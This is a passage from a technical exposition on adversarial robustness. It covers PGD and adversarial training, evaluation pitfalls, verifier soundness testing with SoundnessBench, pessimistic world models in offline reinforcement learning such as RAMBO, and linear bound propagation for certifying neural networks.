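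For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and trained with seven steps of size 2. A pixel with value 100 may take any value from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the slope stays positive, the pixel moves through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. It lowered the accuracy of a network that read handwritten digits from 99.2 percent to 6.4 percent when each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When ε is large, a network trained against FGSM overfits to the narrow range of examples that one step produces, and PGD still fools it. Training against PGD works better but needs a larger network. The smallest networks trained this way predicted the same class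 for every image.

The digit network trained against PGD gave these results:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

A search gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so these accuracies are upper bounds on accuracy against a perfect adversary. Accuracy was still falling at the largest search effort tested. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images and 45.8 percent of images altered by 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2 percent on unaltered images with ordinary training, so adversarial training reduced accuracy on those images.

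To justify trusting PGD, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. If 100,000 random starts all miss a peak, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts lead to it. This is useful evidence about random-start searches, but some other method might still find a narrow, higher peak.

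### Danskin's theorem

Training also requires the gradient of the worst-case loss φ(θ), the maximum of L over the set S of allowed changes to one image. By Danskin's theorem, if L varies smoothly with θ, S is compact, and only one disturbance δ* reaches the maximum, then the gradient of φ equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. A small change in the weights also shifts the worst disturbance, but because δ* already maximizes the loss, that shift has no first-order effect on it. The trainer can therefore find the worst disturbance, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the altered image.

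The theorem applies only if the search finds the true maximum of the loss. Suppose the model has one weight θ and the adversary has two options, A and B. The loss is 1 + θ under A and 2 − θ under B. At θ = 0 the worst case is B, with a loss of 2, so training should raise θ toward its best value, 0.5, where both losses are 1.5. If the search only ever finds A, the measured loss is 1 and rises with θ, so training lowers θ. By the time θ reaches −1, the measured loss has fallen from 1 to 0, while the true worst-case loss has risen from 2 to 3.

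When two disturbances are equally bad, a step that lowers the loss under one can raise it under the other. The photonic algorithm therefore looked for a direction away from all the bad neighbors at once, while standard adversarial training uses one disturbance per image.

Mądry and colleagues noted that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLUs put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. The measured loss also falls steadily in the example with A and B, so such a curve can't be used to distinguish good training from bad. That requires a stronger search or a sound upper bound.

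### Defenses that only survived weak search

Some early claims of resistance could not have been true. Mądry and colleagues cite Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70 percent accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. Shaham and colleagues had tested only against FGSM.

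Other defenses failed in less obvious ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) took as its test case the defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Its attacks circumvented seven of the nine. The paper traces such failures to obfuscated gradients, meaning that a defense makes gradient search fail while leaving the adversarial examples in place. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens:

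- A defense can shatter the gradient, so that the slope is missing or wrong.
- It can randomize the network or its input, so that the slope changes from one run to the next.
- It can pass the image through the network many times, which makes the slope vanish or explode.

A defense that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the image is an example of shattering. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the output, so the slope is zero, PGD stays where it started, and the defense appears perfect. An attacker can get around the rounding by ignoring it when computing slopes and applying it only when measuring the loss. Against a randomized defense, an attacker can average the slope over many runs.

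A search can also estimate the slope from loss values alone, without computing gradients. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) does this with a method called SPSA. SPSA picks a random list v of +1s and −1s, one per pixel, and measures the loss at the image plus dv and at the image minus dv, where d is a small number. Subtracting the second loss from the first, dividing by 2d, and multiplying by a pixel's entry in v gives a rough slope for that pixel.

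For example, if the loss on a two-pixel image is 3x₁ + x₂, the estimate is (4, 4) for v = (1, 1) and (2, −2) for v = (1, −1). Their average is (3, 1), the exact slope. Each estimate needs two loss values regardless of the number of pixels, but a large image needs many random lists v for a good average. The two losses are computed at points a finite distance apart, so their difference can be nonzero even where the exact slope is zero.

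The paper reports that SPSA reliably found adversarial examples, and it considers the choice of gradient-free optimizer fairly unimportant.

Some defenses withstand stronger search. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) attacked its strongest adversarially trained model with SPSA, a gradient-free method, using a batch of 8,192 in each of 40 steps. Accuracy was 64.9 percent under SPSA and 61.1 percent under PGD, and SPSA rarely found a worse example than PGD did. SPSA should have done better if the model's gradients were hidden, so the result is good evidence that they were not, though both methods could still have missed the same narrow peak in the loss.

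The standard test is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines several attacks that have no settings to tune, so poorly chosen settings cannot make a defense look stronger. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compared it with FGSM, SPSA and two versions of PGD with 100 steps, and AutoAttack always gave the lowest accuracy. A training method called MMA had the highest accuracy under some of the other attacks on several datasets, but the paper's own method beat it by 5.9 to 12.2 percentage points under AutoAttack.

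### Networks with planted counterexamples

When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, researchers usually don't know whether one exists. To test verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to fail at points chosen in advance.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks on random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels. Each network had 20 inputs to classify, and for ten of these they planted a counterexample, an allowed disturbance that should produce the wrong label. Each coordinate of the disturbance had a random sign and a size between 98 and 100 percent of the maximum, so the counterexample lay close to a corner of the allowed box.

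The training loss had two conflicting parts. The first raised the wrong label's score at the planted point slightly above the right label's. It stopped at a margin of 0.01 because a larger margin made the failure easier for an attack to find. The second part was adversarial training on all 20 inputs, using PGD with up to 150 starts and 150 steps, which removed the failures that PGD could find. Correcting the network on one disturbance often made it fail on earlier ones, so each training step also used the last 300 disturbances found for each input.

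In tests on four settings, the networks kept an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten counterexamples hidden with the margin limit, and at most 1.2 without it. When the training loss included only the latest disturbance, as in ordinary adversarial training, none stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked every planted input with PGD, using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. All 260 planted points produced the wrong label, but the attacks found no counterexample around 206 of the inputs, or 79 percent. In two of the networks, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified point. The second network had 75 inputs and a box 0.4 wide in each dimension, so a cube extending 0.00073 to each side of the planted point fills about 10⁻¹⁸³ of the box. The region of wrong answers may extend further in some directions, but random sampling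 would almost certainly miss it.

The networks are small, and Zhou and colleagues built them to have failures that attacks miss, so the 79 percent does not estimate how often ordinary classifiers have such failures. But the experiment shows that the strongest common attacks can miss failures that exist. The attacks found nothing for the inputs with hidden counterexamples, just as they found nothing for the 260 inputs without planted ones.

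### Verifiers that proved false statements

A correct verifier can never prove that a planted input is safe. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 hidden cases, and three of them wrongly certified at least one planted input as safe. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each ran with two ways of splitting the problem into pieces, so the table gives two counts where the results differed.

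| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 or 6 | 9 or 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activations, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

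The last three columns show the number of false proofs of safety. No verifier made a false claim on the other networks, and PyRAT, the fourth verifier, made none on any network.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a software library that both tools use to compute bounds. The library mishandled some average-pooling layers, which replace blocks of numbers with their averages. It assumed that the stride, the distance from one block to the next, equals the kernel size, the width of a block. When the two differed, it returned invalid bounds without warning. The developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, though its developers suspected its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver.

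Researchers had usually checked verifiers by comparing their answers, but two verifiers that share a library can make the same mistake. Comparison also fails when only one tool reaches an answer. At the 2023 verification competition, Marabou marked every property in a vision transformer benchmark as safe, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organizers later found these results unsound.

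SoundnessBench does not catch every bug either. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four networks. When they shrank the bounds, no false proof appeared until the bounds had shrunk by 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network and the tool. When they made the tools skip some of the pieces, no false proof appeared until the tools skipped at least 38 percent of them.

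By 2026 the best verifiers could find most such counterexamples themselves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results on a new SoundnessBench set of 60 problems. A deliberately simple entry, which ran PGD and then computed bounds without splitting the problem, found no counterexamples and proved 11 properties. α,β-CROWN, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one, found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties. It also received one penalty, and NeuralSAT received eight. The organizers penalize wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof.

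The organizers check a claim that a network is unsafe by running the network on the submitted counterexample. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid in one calculation and invalid in the other. There is no equally simple test for a claim of safety. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. Some verifiers already do this, but Zhou and colleagues note that the method is tied to one particular verifier.

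### Charging the adversary for distance

Gradient search can give a guarantee if the inner problem has a better shape. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the hard limit on the disturbance with a price. The adversary may move a data point z₀ anywhere but pays for the distance. With half the squared distance as the cost and γ as the price, the inner problem is

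φ = max over z of g(z), where g(z) = ℓ(z) − (γ/2)‖z − z₀‖².

Here ℓ(z) is the network's loss at z. Suppose ℓ is smooth with constant M, which means that its slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then for any two points z and z′,

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ∇ℓ(z)·(z′ − z) + (M/2)‖z′ − z‖²,

where ∇ℓ(z) is the list of slopes at z. Expanding the cost around z in the same way gives an exact equation with γ/2 in place of M/2. Subtracting it leaves

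g(z′) ≤ g(z) + ∇g(z)·(z′ − z) − ((γ − M)/2)‖z′ − z‖².

If γ is larger than M, the last term is negative for every z′ other than z, and g is strongly concave. If the slope of g is zero at z, the middle term vanishes, so every other point has a lower value. g therefore has only one peak, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to it from any starting point.

The inequality also bounds the error when the ascent stops early. Its right-hand side is at most g(z) + ‖∇g(z)‖²/(2(γ − M)), so adding the second term to g(z), the value the search found, gives a sound upper bound on φ. With this bound, the search can support a claim of safety as well as refute one.

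A guarantee for a hard limit follows in one line. If half the squared distance from z₀ to z is at most ρ, then

ℓ(z) = g(z) + (γ/2)‖z − z₀‖² ≤ φ + γρ.

As with the planes in the duality formula, every price gives a valid bound, and the best price gives the tightest one. For example, let ℓ(z) = sin z, for which M is 1, and take z₀ = 0 and γ = 2. Gradient ascent finds the peak of sin z − z² at z = 0.45, where φ = 0.23. The bound on the loss then compares with the truth as follows:

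| Largest allowed move | True worst loss | Upper bound with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.23 |

The bound is exact at 0.45, the distance the adversary moves at this value of γ. The γ that gives an exact bound falls as the move gets larger. For a move of 1 it is 0.54, which is below M, where the proof of concavity no longer applies. The condition γ > M therefore limits exact bounds in this example to moves of less than about 0.74. In general, the adversary moves a distance equal to the slope of the loss at its final point divided by γ. A loss that curves sharply needs a large γ to satisfy the condition, so it allows only small moves.

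Sinha and colleagues apply the same idea to whole datasets. Their uncertainty set, a Wasserstein ball, contains every probability distribution that an adversary can reach from the original one within an average transport cost of ρ. Because the limit applies to the average, the adversary can move some images far and leave others alone. The guarantee bounds the average loss, so it can hold while the network fails on some individual images. Extending it from the training sample to unseen data adds a term to the bound, which they warn may be too large for security-critical uses. They also give a version for a fixed set of test images that does not need this term.

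Plain ReLU networks fall outside the theory because their slope jumps at each kink, so no finite M exists. Near zero, the three-neuron network N from the first section equals −3z on the left and z on the right. With γ = 10 and z₀ = 0.05, gradient ascent moves right and stops at z = 0.15, where g is 0.10, but the true maximum is 0.30, at z = −0.25. Raising γ does not remove the problem, because for every γ above 6, ascent from z₀ finds the wrong peak for all data points between 0 and 1/γ. Sinha and colleagues prove that the penalized inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. They recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), whose slope changes continuously.

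In an experiment on handwritten digits with ELU networks, their method kept at least 99 percent accuracy on unaltered images. It resisted small PGD attacks better than FGSM or PGD training did, but large ones worse. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. With the penalty on perturbations they used, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98 percent of the training images. They suggest checking this by computing the curvature at each data point, but the check is only approximate because the proof needs a limit on the curvature everywhere the adversary might move an image.

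For larger disturbances or ReLU networks, a trainer can minimize a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss found by a search. Bertsimas, Boix, Villalobos Carballo and den Hertog derived such a bound for disturbances whose absolute pixel changes sum to at most a set amount. They split each layer into a convex part and a concave part, which reduces the inner maximum to a finite list of cases, two for each input number. A 28 × 28 digit image gives 1,568 cases, while a box that lets every pixel change independently has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. They found that this bound generally gave the highest accuracy under attack for larger disturbances, but that it needed much more memory when the inputs were large.

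## A reinforcement-learning world model trained to be pessimistic

When a trainer searches for a harmful change to an image, the classifier's weights stay fixed. If the network is itself the world model, its weights are uncertain too, because many networks fit the same data but disagree on inputs outside that data. This happens in offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. In the offline version, the agent cannot experiment, often because experiments would be costly or dangerous, so it has only a fixed dataset of past transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

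Model-based methods train a neural network to predict the next state and reward, then train a policy on simulated experience from that network. The policy learns to favor actions whose rewards the network overestimates, which researchers call model exploitation. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example. The dataset contained only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of these was 0.3. The fitted network predicted the best outcome for an action near 1, where it had no data, so ordinary training chose that action.

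One remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods typically measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several trained networks differ. Rigter and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable for neural networks. Their method, RAMBO, instead trains the network to predict bad outcomes wherever they are consistent with the data.

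### The worst model that fits the data

The objective comes from Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*:

max over π of min over T in M of V(π, T).

The value V(π, T) is the expected total reward of policy π if the world behaves like model T, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. The policy is the decision and the model is the disturbance. Because value measures benefit rather than harm, the inner maximization becomes a minimization, and a guarantee needs a sound lower bound instead of an upper one.

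The uncertainty set M contains every candidate model whose average squared distance from the best-fitting one, over the state-action pairs in the dataset, is at most ξ. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Nothing restricts the models on pairs outside the dataset.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, and a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one 0. Of 100 records, 95 are of action A, with 57 good outcomes, and five are of action B, with four good outcomes. None are of action C. The best fit gives A a value of 6 and B a value of 8. With ξ = 0.01, the worst model for A satisfies 0.95(0.6 − p)² = 0.01, where p is the probability of a good outcome, so p ≈ 0.497 and the value is 4.97. The same calculation gives 3.53 for B, and C can be worth 0. An agent that must commit to a single action should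 therefore pick A.

### What the guarantee needs

Uehara and Sun prove that the policy π̂ that solves this problem is nearly as good as any policy π* that the data cover well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ c(1 − γ)⁻² √(C ln(c′K/δ)/n).

Here V written without a model is the value in the real world, n is the number of transitions, K is the number of candidate models, and c and c′ are constants. C is small if the dataset covers the states and actions π* visits.

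The main step of the proof bounds the loss V(π*) − V(π̂). Let W(π) be the lowest value of π over all models in M. If the true model is in M, then V(π̂) ≥ W(π̂). Because π̂ maximizes W, we also have W(π̂) ≥ W(π*). So the loss is at most V(π*) − W(π*), which is small if π* has nearly the same value under every model in M.

The first inequality requires W to be the true minimum, but a search returns a larger number, which may exceed the real value. If someone could prove that the search's number for π̂ is at most η too high, the same argument would hold with η added to the loss. A sound lower bound for just the final policy would therefore be enough. Uehara and Sun give no way to compute one, and they write that their min-max step "is not computationally efficient". They also offer a method that randomly samples models consistent with the data, but its guarantee holds on average, not in the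 worst case.

Even with an exact minimum, the theorem would be weak for large networks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the setting RAMBO uses, no value exceeds 100, but the factor (1 − γ)⁻² is 10,000. The bound is informative only if n is larger than about 10,000 · c²C ln(c′K/δ). One hidden layer in RAMBO's networks has 40,000 weights, and the logarithm of the number of ways to set them in 32-bit arithmetic is about 887,000. With c and C equal to 1, that layer alone would require about 9 billion transitions. Uehara and Sun also give a finer measure of the size of a model class, which might lower this figure.

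### RAMBO's alternating steps

RAMBO replaces the inner minimum with training steps on the model's weights φ. The loss is

λV(π, T_φ) − average over the data of log T_φ(s′, r | s, a),

where T_φ(s′, r | s, a) is the probability density that the model gives to next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. The second term is the usual likelihood term, which keeps the model close to the data. The first rewards the model for making the current policy do badly, and λ sets its weight.

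The gradient of the first term is an average over experience simulated with the current policy and model:

∇V = average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇ log T_φ(s′, r | s, a).

Q(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a and then following the policy, so the bracket measures how much better an outcome is than expected. A descent step makes better-than-expected outcomes less likely. For action A, a good outcome is 4 better than expected and a bad one is 6 worse. If p is a logistic function of a single weight, the gradient is 0.6·4·0.4 + 0.4·(−6)·(−0.6) = 2.4. A step of size 0.1 lowers p from 0.60 to 0.54.

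The algorithm first fits seven networks by likelihood alone and keeps the best five. It then runs 2,000 rounds, each with 1,000 updates to the policy and 1,000 to the model. In the one-dimensional example, the model learned to predict poor outcomes outside the dataset, and the policy settled near 0.3.

If the model reached the exact minimum of this loss, the three actions would have these values:

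| Action | Records | Best fit | Worst model in M, ξ = 0.01 | RAMBO's loss, λ = 0.0003 | RAMBO's loss, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 6.00 | 4.97 | 5.99 | 5.48 |
| B | 5 | 8.00 | 3.53 | 7.90 | 1.88 |
| C | 0 | arbitrary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any positive λ makes C worthless, but the treatment of B depends heavily on λ. RAMBO also rescales the value term, so these λ values do not exactly match those in its experiments.

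### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The theorem requires a set with a known radius ξ, which RAMBO does not have. Rigter and colleagues start from the constrained problem, where the multiplier λ should be adjusted until the constraint holds, but they then fix λ by hand. In the table, λ = 0.02 moves the model an average squared distance of 0.0026 for policy A and 0.019 for policy B, so the same λ corresponds to different radii for different policies.

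They also replace total variation with likelihood. Uehara and Sun have a likelihood version of the theorem, but Chen, Xu and colleagues say in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that two lemmas in its proof are incorrect. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) analyzes the same likelihood algorithm directly and gives its own guarantee, so this departure seems the least serious.

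The true model must also be in the candidate set M. RAMBO's networks predict a normal distribution, but the simulated robots in its main tests move deterministically. The total variation distance between a normal distribution and a deterministic outcome is always 1, the maximum, no matter how accurate the prediction is. Strictly, then, the true model is outside M for every ξ below 1.

The largest gap is in the inner minimization, which RAMBO only approximates. Value is not convex in the model's weights, so gradient steps can stop at a poor local minimum, as PGD can on images. The gradient is inexact too, because RAMBO estimates V and Q with another trained network and simulates only two or five steps at a time from states in the dataset. In a one-step test, its value estimates for actions outside the dataset were still too high after five rounds and had fallen by round 50. Pessimism therefore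 depends on how long training runs, and the estimates are not guaranteed to be lower bounds at any given round. The outer maximization over policies is also approximate.

In some of the reported experiments, Rigter and colleagues switched the adversary off. They tried three settings per dataset, including one without the adversary (λ = 0), which performed best on four of the 12 robot datasets.

### Benchmark scores

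The main benchmark was D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Its scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Twelve of the datasets cover three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

| Method | Total over 12 robot datasets |
|---|---|
| RAMBO, best of three settings | 826.2 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen without the simulator | 785.5 |
| Best competing method | 773.0 |
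| RAMBO with λ = 0 | 694.4 |

The adversary raised scores by about 11 points per dataset on average, but the gain was uneven. On one dataset for the Hopper robot the score rose from 47.5 to 92.8, while on one for HalfCheetah it rose only from 92.9 to 93.7. Choosing the best of three settings by running policies in the simulator uses information that an offline agent would not have, so 785.5 is the fairer figure. On maze navigation, RAMBO scored only 67.0 in total over six datasets, compared with 378.0 for the best method without a world model.

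These scores are good evidence that the adversary limits model exploitation. But they measure average performance in one simulator, so we can't tell from them how close the search came to the worst model.

### Successors

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, found that RAMBO's adversary works only in a narrow range of λ. On a HalfCheetah dataset, raising λ from 0 to 0.005 did not clearly change the estimated values. At 0.05 the estimates diverged to very negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradients also exploded.

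Their replacement, ROMI, searches over next states instead of weights. It trains the model to predict states whose value is close to the lowest value within a distance ξ of the recorded next state. They justify this by equating the worst model in a Wasserstein ball with the worst state within ξ, but the two are not equal in general, because the ball limits only the average distance that probability moves. Suppose the next state is 0, and value is 1 everywhere except near 2, where it drops to 0. With ξ = 1, a model can move half the probability to 2 and halve the expected value, but every state within distance 1 has value 1. ROMI also takes the lowest value among random samples of nearby states, which can only overestimate the minimum. It still scored 953.5 on the robot datasets, against 804.1 for RAMBO in the same comparison.

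Chen and colleagues treat the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, so each policy update also accounts for how the worst model will shift in response. By Danskin's theorem, this correction vanishes when the model is already the single worst one in the set. On the dataset where they tested it, the correction raised returns substantially over alternating updates, which suggests that the model usually had not reached that worst case. Their own theorem assumes an exact solution, but their updates converge only to a local equilibrium, and only from a nearby start. When they added 5 percent noise to the movements in nine robot datasets, the method still scored 93.4, while RAMBO fell from 82.7 to 66.0.

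Among other successors, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to minimize the policy's advantage over a reference policy. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the set with a handful of trained networks. The minimum over these networks can be computed exactly, but the true model may not be among them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops explicit pessimism. None of these methods certifies the inner minimum over all models that fit the data.

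### Why weights are harder to bound than inputs

A certificate would have to bound a network's behavior over a set of weights. Verifiers for image classifiers bound it over a set of inputs, which is easier for three reasons.

The model has many more weights than inputs. HalfCheetah's state and action together make 23 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half gives 2²³ boxes, about 8 million, which a computer could check one by one. Doing the same for the 40,000 weights in one hidden layer gives 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

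Uncertain weights also multiply uncertain activations. With fixed weights, a layer's weighted sum is linear in its inputs, so only activation functions such as ReLUs need a relaxation. If a weight w and an activation x can both vary between −1 and 1, their product is 1 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1). Any concave upper bound must therefore be at least 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), where the true product is 0. The uncertainty also compounds with depth. In a chain of five neurons with weights of 1 and an input of 1, changing the input by 10 percent changes the output by 10 percent, while changing every weight by up to 10 percent lets the output range from 0.59 to 1.61.

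The third difficulty is that a simulated run uses the same weights at every step. Suppose a robot moves right by 1 + w and then left by 1 + w, where w is a model error between -0.1 and 0.1. The robot always returns to its starting point, but a bound that lets w differ between the two steps allows it to end up 0.2 away. Some robot planners instead use interval models, for which the inner problem can be solved exactly.

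*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how far a classifier's margin can move when every weight in a layer changes by a small amount. The bound multiplies the norms of all later layers, which measure how much each can amplify a signal. If three later layers can each double a signal, the bound multiplies a change by eight, even if no input makes all three layers double it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) calls such bounds far less precise than its own result because they take the worst case at each layer. These bounds also cover only one prediction, whereas the value of a policy depends on a long chain of them.

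## Guaranteed bounds for a known neural network

Uncertain weights caused most of the trouble in a pessimistic world model. When the weights are fixed and only the input varies, software can compute a sound upper bound on a network's output, then tighten it until it proves a property or finds a counterexample. The steps are easiest to follow on the three-neuron network from the first section,

N(z) = relu(z) + 3·relu(−z) − 5·relu(−z − 0.5), with z between −1 and 1.

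Its true maximum is 1.5, at z = −0.5. Gradient ascent can miss that point and return 1, and the duality formula gave an upper bound of 3.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic carries a range of possible values through the network. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) and relu(−z) each lie between 0 and 1. The third neuron's input, −z − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. An upper bound on N takes the largest output for each neuron with a positive weight and the smallest for each neuron with a negative weight:

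N(z) ≤ 1·1 + 3·1 − 5·0 = 4.

The bound is sound but far from 1.5. The first neuron reaches 1 only at z = 1, and the second only at z = −1. Interval arithmetic ignores that all three neurons receive the same z.

### Replacing each neuron by a line

Linear bound propagation keeps track of z by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input t lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and relu(t) = t. If u is at most 0, it is always off and relu(t) = 0. Verifiers call such neurons stable, and for them a single line is exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines

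αt ≤ relu(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range from l to u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

All three neurons of N are unstable. A neuron with a positive weight needs its upper line, and a neuron with a negative weight needs its lower line:

| Neuron | Weight | Range of its input | Line | Weight times line |
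|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(z) | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5z + 0.5 | 0.5z + 0.5 |
| relu(−z) | 3 | −1 to 1 | −0.5z + 0.5 | −1.5z + 1.5 |
| relu(−z − 0.5) | −5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | α(−z − 0.5) | 5αz + 2.5α |

Adding the last column gives

N(z) ≤ (5α − 1)z + 2 + 2.5α.

A linear function on [−1, 1] is largest at one of the ends, so N is at most |5α − 1| + 2 + 2.5α.

CROWN, a bound-propagation algorithm from 2018, sets the slope α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small. The third neuron has u = 0.5 and l = −1.5, so its slope is 0. The bound is then 2 − z, which is at most 3.

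Setting α = 0.2 gives a better bound. For α below 0.2 the bound equals 3 − 2.5α, which falls as α grows, and above 0.2 it equals 1 + 7.5α, which rises. At α = 0.2 the coefficient of z is zero, so the bound is constant at 2.5.

A real network has thousands of such slopes, and the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient steps. This is a local search, like the search for a harmful disturbance, but it cannot cause a false claim of safety. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search too early only loosens the bound.

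For a deeper network, the algorithm works backward from the output. It replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, substitutes the weighted sums that feed them, and repeats until only the input remains. At every layer, the sign of each coefficient determines whether the algorithm uses the upper or the lower line. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

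The lines also require a range for every hidden neuron's input, which the verifier can compute by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. Looseness in these ranges then builds up from layer to layer. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron relu(N(z) − 2). The true value of N never exceeds 1.5, so this neuron is always off. But the verifier must allow it an output of up to 2 under the interval bound of 4, and up to 0.5 under the bound of 2.5, so the neuron still counts as unstable even with the tighter bound.

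The same procedure works for any operation that has linear bounds, including sines and products. The bounds for products are loose, which is one reason uncertain weights are hard to handle.

### The last step is a robust counterpart

After the substitutions, the verifier has to maximize a linear function a·x + c over the allowed inputs. The buyer with uncertain prices faced the same problem, and the same formulas solve it. If every input may move by up to ε from a starting point x₀, the maximum is

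a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

As in the buyer's table, the sum in brackets becomes the Euclidean length of a if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, and the largest |aᵢ| if the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes. The extra term is always ε times the dual norm of a, the measure of size that duality pairs with the one used to limit the change.

The slope α fits into this scheme as well. The operator who needs the smallest safety buffer b for N can solve

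minimize b subject to t + 2 + 2.5α ≤ b, t ≥ 5α − 1, t ≥ 1 − 5α, 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The slope is now a variable alongside b, because one slope that works is enough to prove the buffer safe. The solution is α = 0.2, t = 0 and b = 2.5. This is ordinary convex robust optimization applied to a linear envelope of the network. The solution is exact for the envelope, but because the envelope differs from N, the buffer is 2.5 when 1.5 would be enough.

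### The dual network

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, reached bounds of this kind through duality. Their starting point is to let each neuron's output be a free variable that only has to stay between the neuron's lines. For N, with outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, this gives the linear program

maximize h₁ + 3h₂ − 5h₃

subject to h₁ ≤ 0.5z + 0.5, h₂ ≤ −0.5z + 0.5, h₃ ≥ 0, h₃ ≥ −z − 0.5, −1 ≤ z ≤ 1.

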